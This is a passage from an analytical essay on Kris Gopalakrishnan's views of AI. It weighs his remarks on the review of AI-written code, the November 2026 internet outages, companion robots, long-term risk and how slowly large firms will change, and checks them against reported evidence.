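That last point complicates his plan. Programmers have usually learned to judge code by writing a lot of it, often in supervised junior jobs. If AI takes over the junior work, companies will need more expert reviewers, but fewer people will be gaining the experience to become one. Retraining helps engineers who already have that experience, but someone would have to pay for new graduates to get practice that no longer earns the company anything.

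The other problem is the volume of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language in eleven days. The original had about 535,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need more than 1,300 hours to read that much code once, or about eight months of full-time work. A company that required people to review every line would lose most of the speed it had gained. In practice, certification would have to rely largely on automated tests, mathematical proofs of key properties and checks by other AI systems, with people concentrating on the riskiest parts and taking responsibility for the result.

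In these reports, Gopalakrishnan spoke of certification as a skill, not as a legal requirement. Even if no rule required one, a record of competent review could matter in court under the graded liability that the Guidelines propose.

### Old software and internet outages

A few weeks later, in a post on X that Faisal quoted on 6 December 2026, he warned that the world could be entering "the dark ages of internet with frequent outages a daily phenomenon". He wrote that organisations would scramble to patch old code whose remaining bugs AI now exposes. He added, "But this will too pass when we fix the most".

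He was writing after a run of outages in November that had locked Americans out of bank accounts and stopped them from boarding flights. At the time, Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages were probably unrelated, although the weaknesses they revealed might be connected. By 3 December, according to James Lindsay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, officials had ruled out hostile governments and criminal hackers, and the cause appeared to be companies' efforts to patch flaws that AI had found.

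Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, explained on American television that patching can cause outages because old systems depend on one another in ways that nobody has fully documented. A company that learns of a serious flaw has to fix it before an attacker finds it too, which leaves less time to test whether the fix breaks something else. Smith told people to prepare for months of possible disruption. He also said that Microsoft's own outage had nothing to do with AI. Prokerala's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026) reports that he blamed the interaction of a four-month-old update with a more recent one and with shifting network traffic. Lindsay's list of affected services includes Microsoft 365, so the patching explanation does not cover every case.

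This evidence supports the mechanism in Gopalakrishnan's post better than it supports daily outages, since one bad month is weak evidence for those. His confidence that the trouble will pass assumes that the stock of old bugs is limited and that engineers clear it faster than new ones arrive. Yet in November he had warned that AI-written code introduces new errors and security holes, and companies are now producing such code very quickly. Better models will also find subtler flaws in software that today's models have already checked. The disruption could still be temporary, but only if review improves along with bug discovery.

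### Companion robots

At the February 2026 summit, a reporter asked Gopalakrishnan about humanoid robots and AI companions. "Whether we like it or not, it's happening," he replied. He attributed the demand to loneliness, saying that people no longer have companions in society, so they turn to machines. He said that whether this is right is "a different question" and that it will change us.

In Republic World's report, he did not say how it would change people or whether the change would be for the worse. The loneliness explanation could support either view. A talking robot may comfort a widower whose children live abroad, but it may also make him less likely to visit a neighbour.

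In 2018 he had used nearly the same words about AI in general, calling it a transition that was bound to happen "whether we like it or not". It is reasonable to predict that people will buy companion robots, but the prediction is less useful as a reason to put off the ethical question, because manufacturers are already deciding how companions behave. They choose whether a companion is designed to keep a user talking when he wants to stop, how it responds when he mentions suicide, and whether it will act as a friend to a nine-year-old. A government can regulate each of those choices without trying to halt the technology. Vaishnaw has said that India's planned consultation on AI rules will cover psychological harm to users, so the ministry is now due to consider part of the question Gopalakrishnan set aside.

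### Long-term risk

The 2018 interview can be misread on this subject because the reporter placed Gopalakrishnan's remarks between warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Hawking, the physicist, had said in Lisbon in 2017 that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation. Musk called it more dangerous than nuclear warheads and wanted a regulator to oversee it. The article describes Gopalakrishnan as "countering" the two men and as having "allayed unknown fears".

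His quoted words are much milder. He said that "risks are inherent even in AI", as they are in any technology, but that he expected its adoption to turn out well, and he then talked about cheaper health care. The other quotations concern jobs and retraining. He does not mention Hawking, Musk or machines more intelligent than people in any of the quotations, and the article does not show that the reporter asked him about their warnings. The only response it attributes to him is a paraphrase, that the answer to disruptive technologies is to adopt them. He may not have meant this as a reply to Hawking. It would be a weak one, because Hawking was asking how to keep control of AI after people had adopted it.

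His reported remarks since then include nothing on superintelligence or on losing control of AI systems. The Guidelines list loss of control as a separate risk. His 2026 comments on back doors and outages are about security and reliability, so they don't show what he thinks about superintelligence or loss of control.

### The pace of change

Gopalakrishnan has consistently expected AI to change business slowly. In November 2025 he told The Economic Times that AI was where computing had been in the 1980s and would affect industries "for the next 30 to 50 years, maybe faster", according to Telecomlive's *R&D investments will decide India’s AI tech gains*. He gave a shorter period for his own sector in 2026, at the Karnataka meeting of the Confederation of Indian Industry. Telecomlive's *IT transformation may take up to a decade, says Kris Gopalakrishnan* reports that he expected AI to transform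 information technology over five to ten years and said investors should not read the recent swings in IT shares after announcements by Anthropic as an immediate threat. The second forecast covers only IT, so it does not necessarily revise the first.

His reason is that large organisations are hard to change. In February 2026 he said that AI was already benefiting individuals, who use it to summarise documents and pick out the main points of financial spreadsheets. Connecting it to a company's central systems and redesigning how the company works would take longer, he said. In November he added that big firms would not replace established systems quickly, because they have to keep old and new software compatible, prepare documentation and train staff.

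AI's abilities are growing much faster than that timetable might suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. The length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. Nobody knows how long the trend will last, but at that rate the length would double more than sixteen times in five years.

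Large software projects have sped up as well. Besides the eleven-day move of Bun, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The AI cost about $120,000. Clients have long paid Indian IT companies to staff projects that replace big systems, often for years.

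These cases don't refute Gopalakrishnan's point about large firms, because Bun and GitHub are software specialists rebuilding their own products. A bank has old systems that are connected to dozens of others and were written by people who retired long ago. A mistake could stop salaries from arriving, so a model that succeeds half the time would need extensive checking to be useful there. The November outages show what can happen when companies change such systems in a hurry. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* also found slow progress, with the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit flat at 37%.

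His forecast is less convincing about the IT companies themselves. He argues that clients will keep hiring Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro and Infosys for their experience across banking, insurance and health care, Free Press Journal reports. He may be right, and Infosys's 10.7% revenue growth in the quarter to September 2026 supports him so far. But a client can demand a lower price long before it finishes transforming its business. Once it knows that one engineer with AI can do the work of a team, it has little reason to keep paying for the team. A bank may need ten years to replace its core systems, but the company that maintains them could face a cheaper contract at the next renewal.
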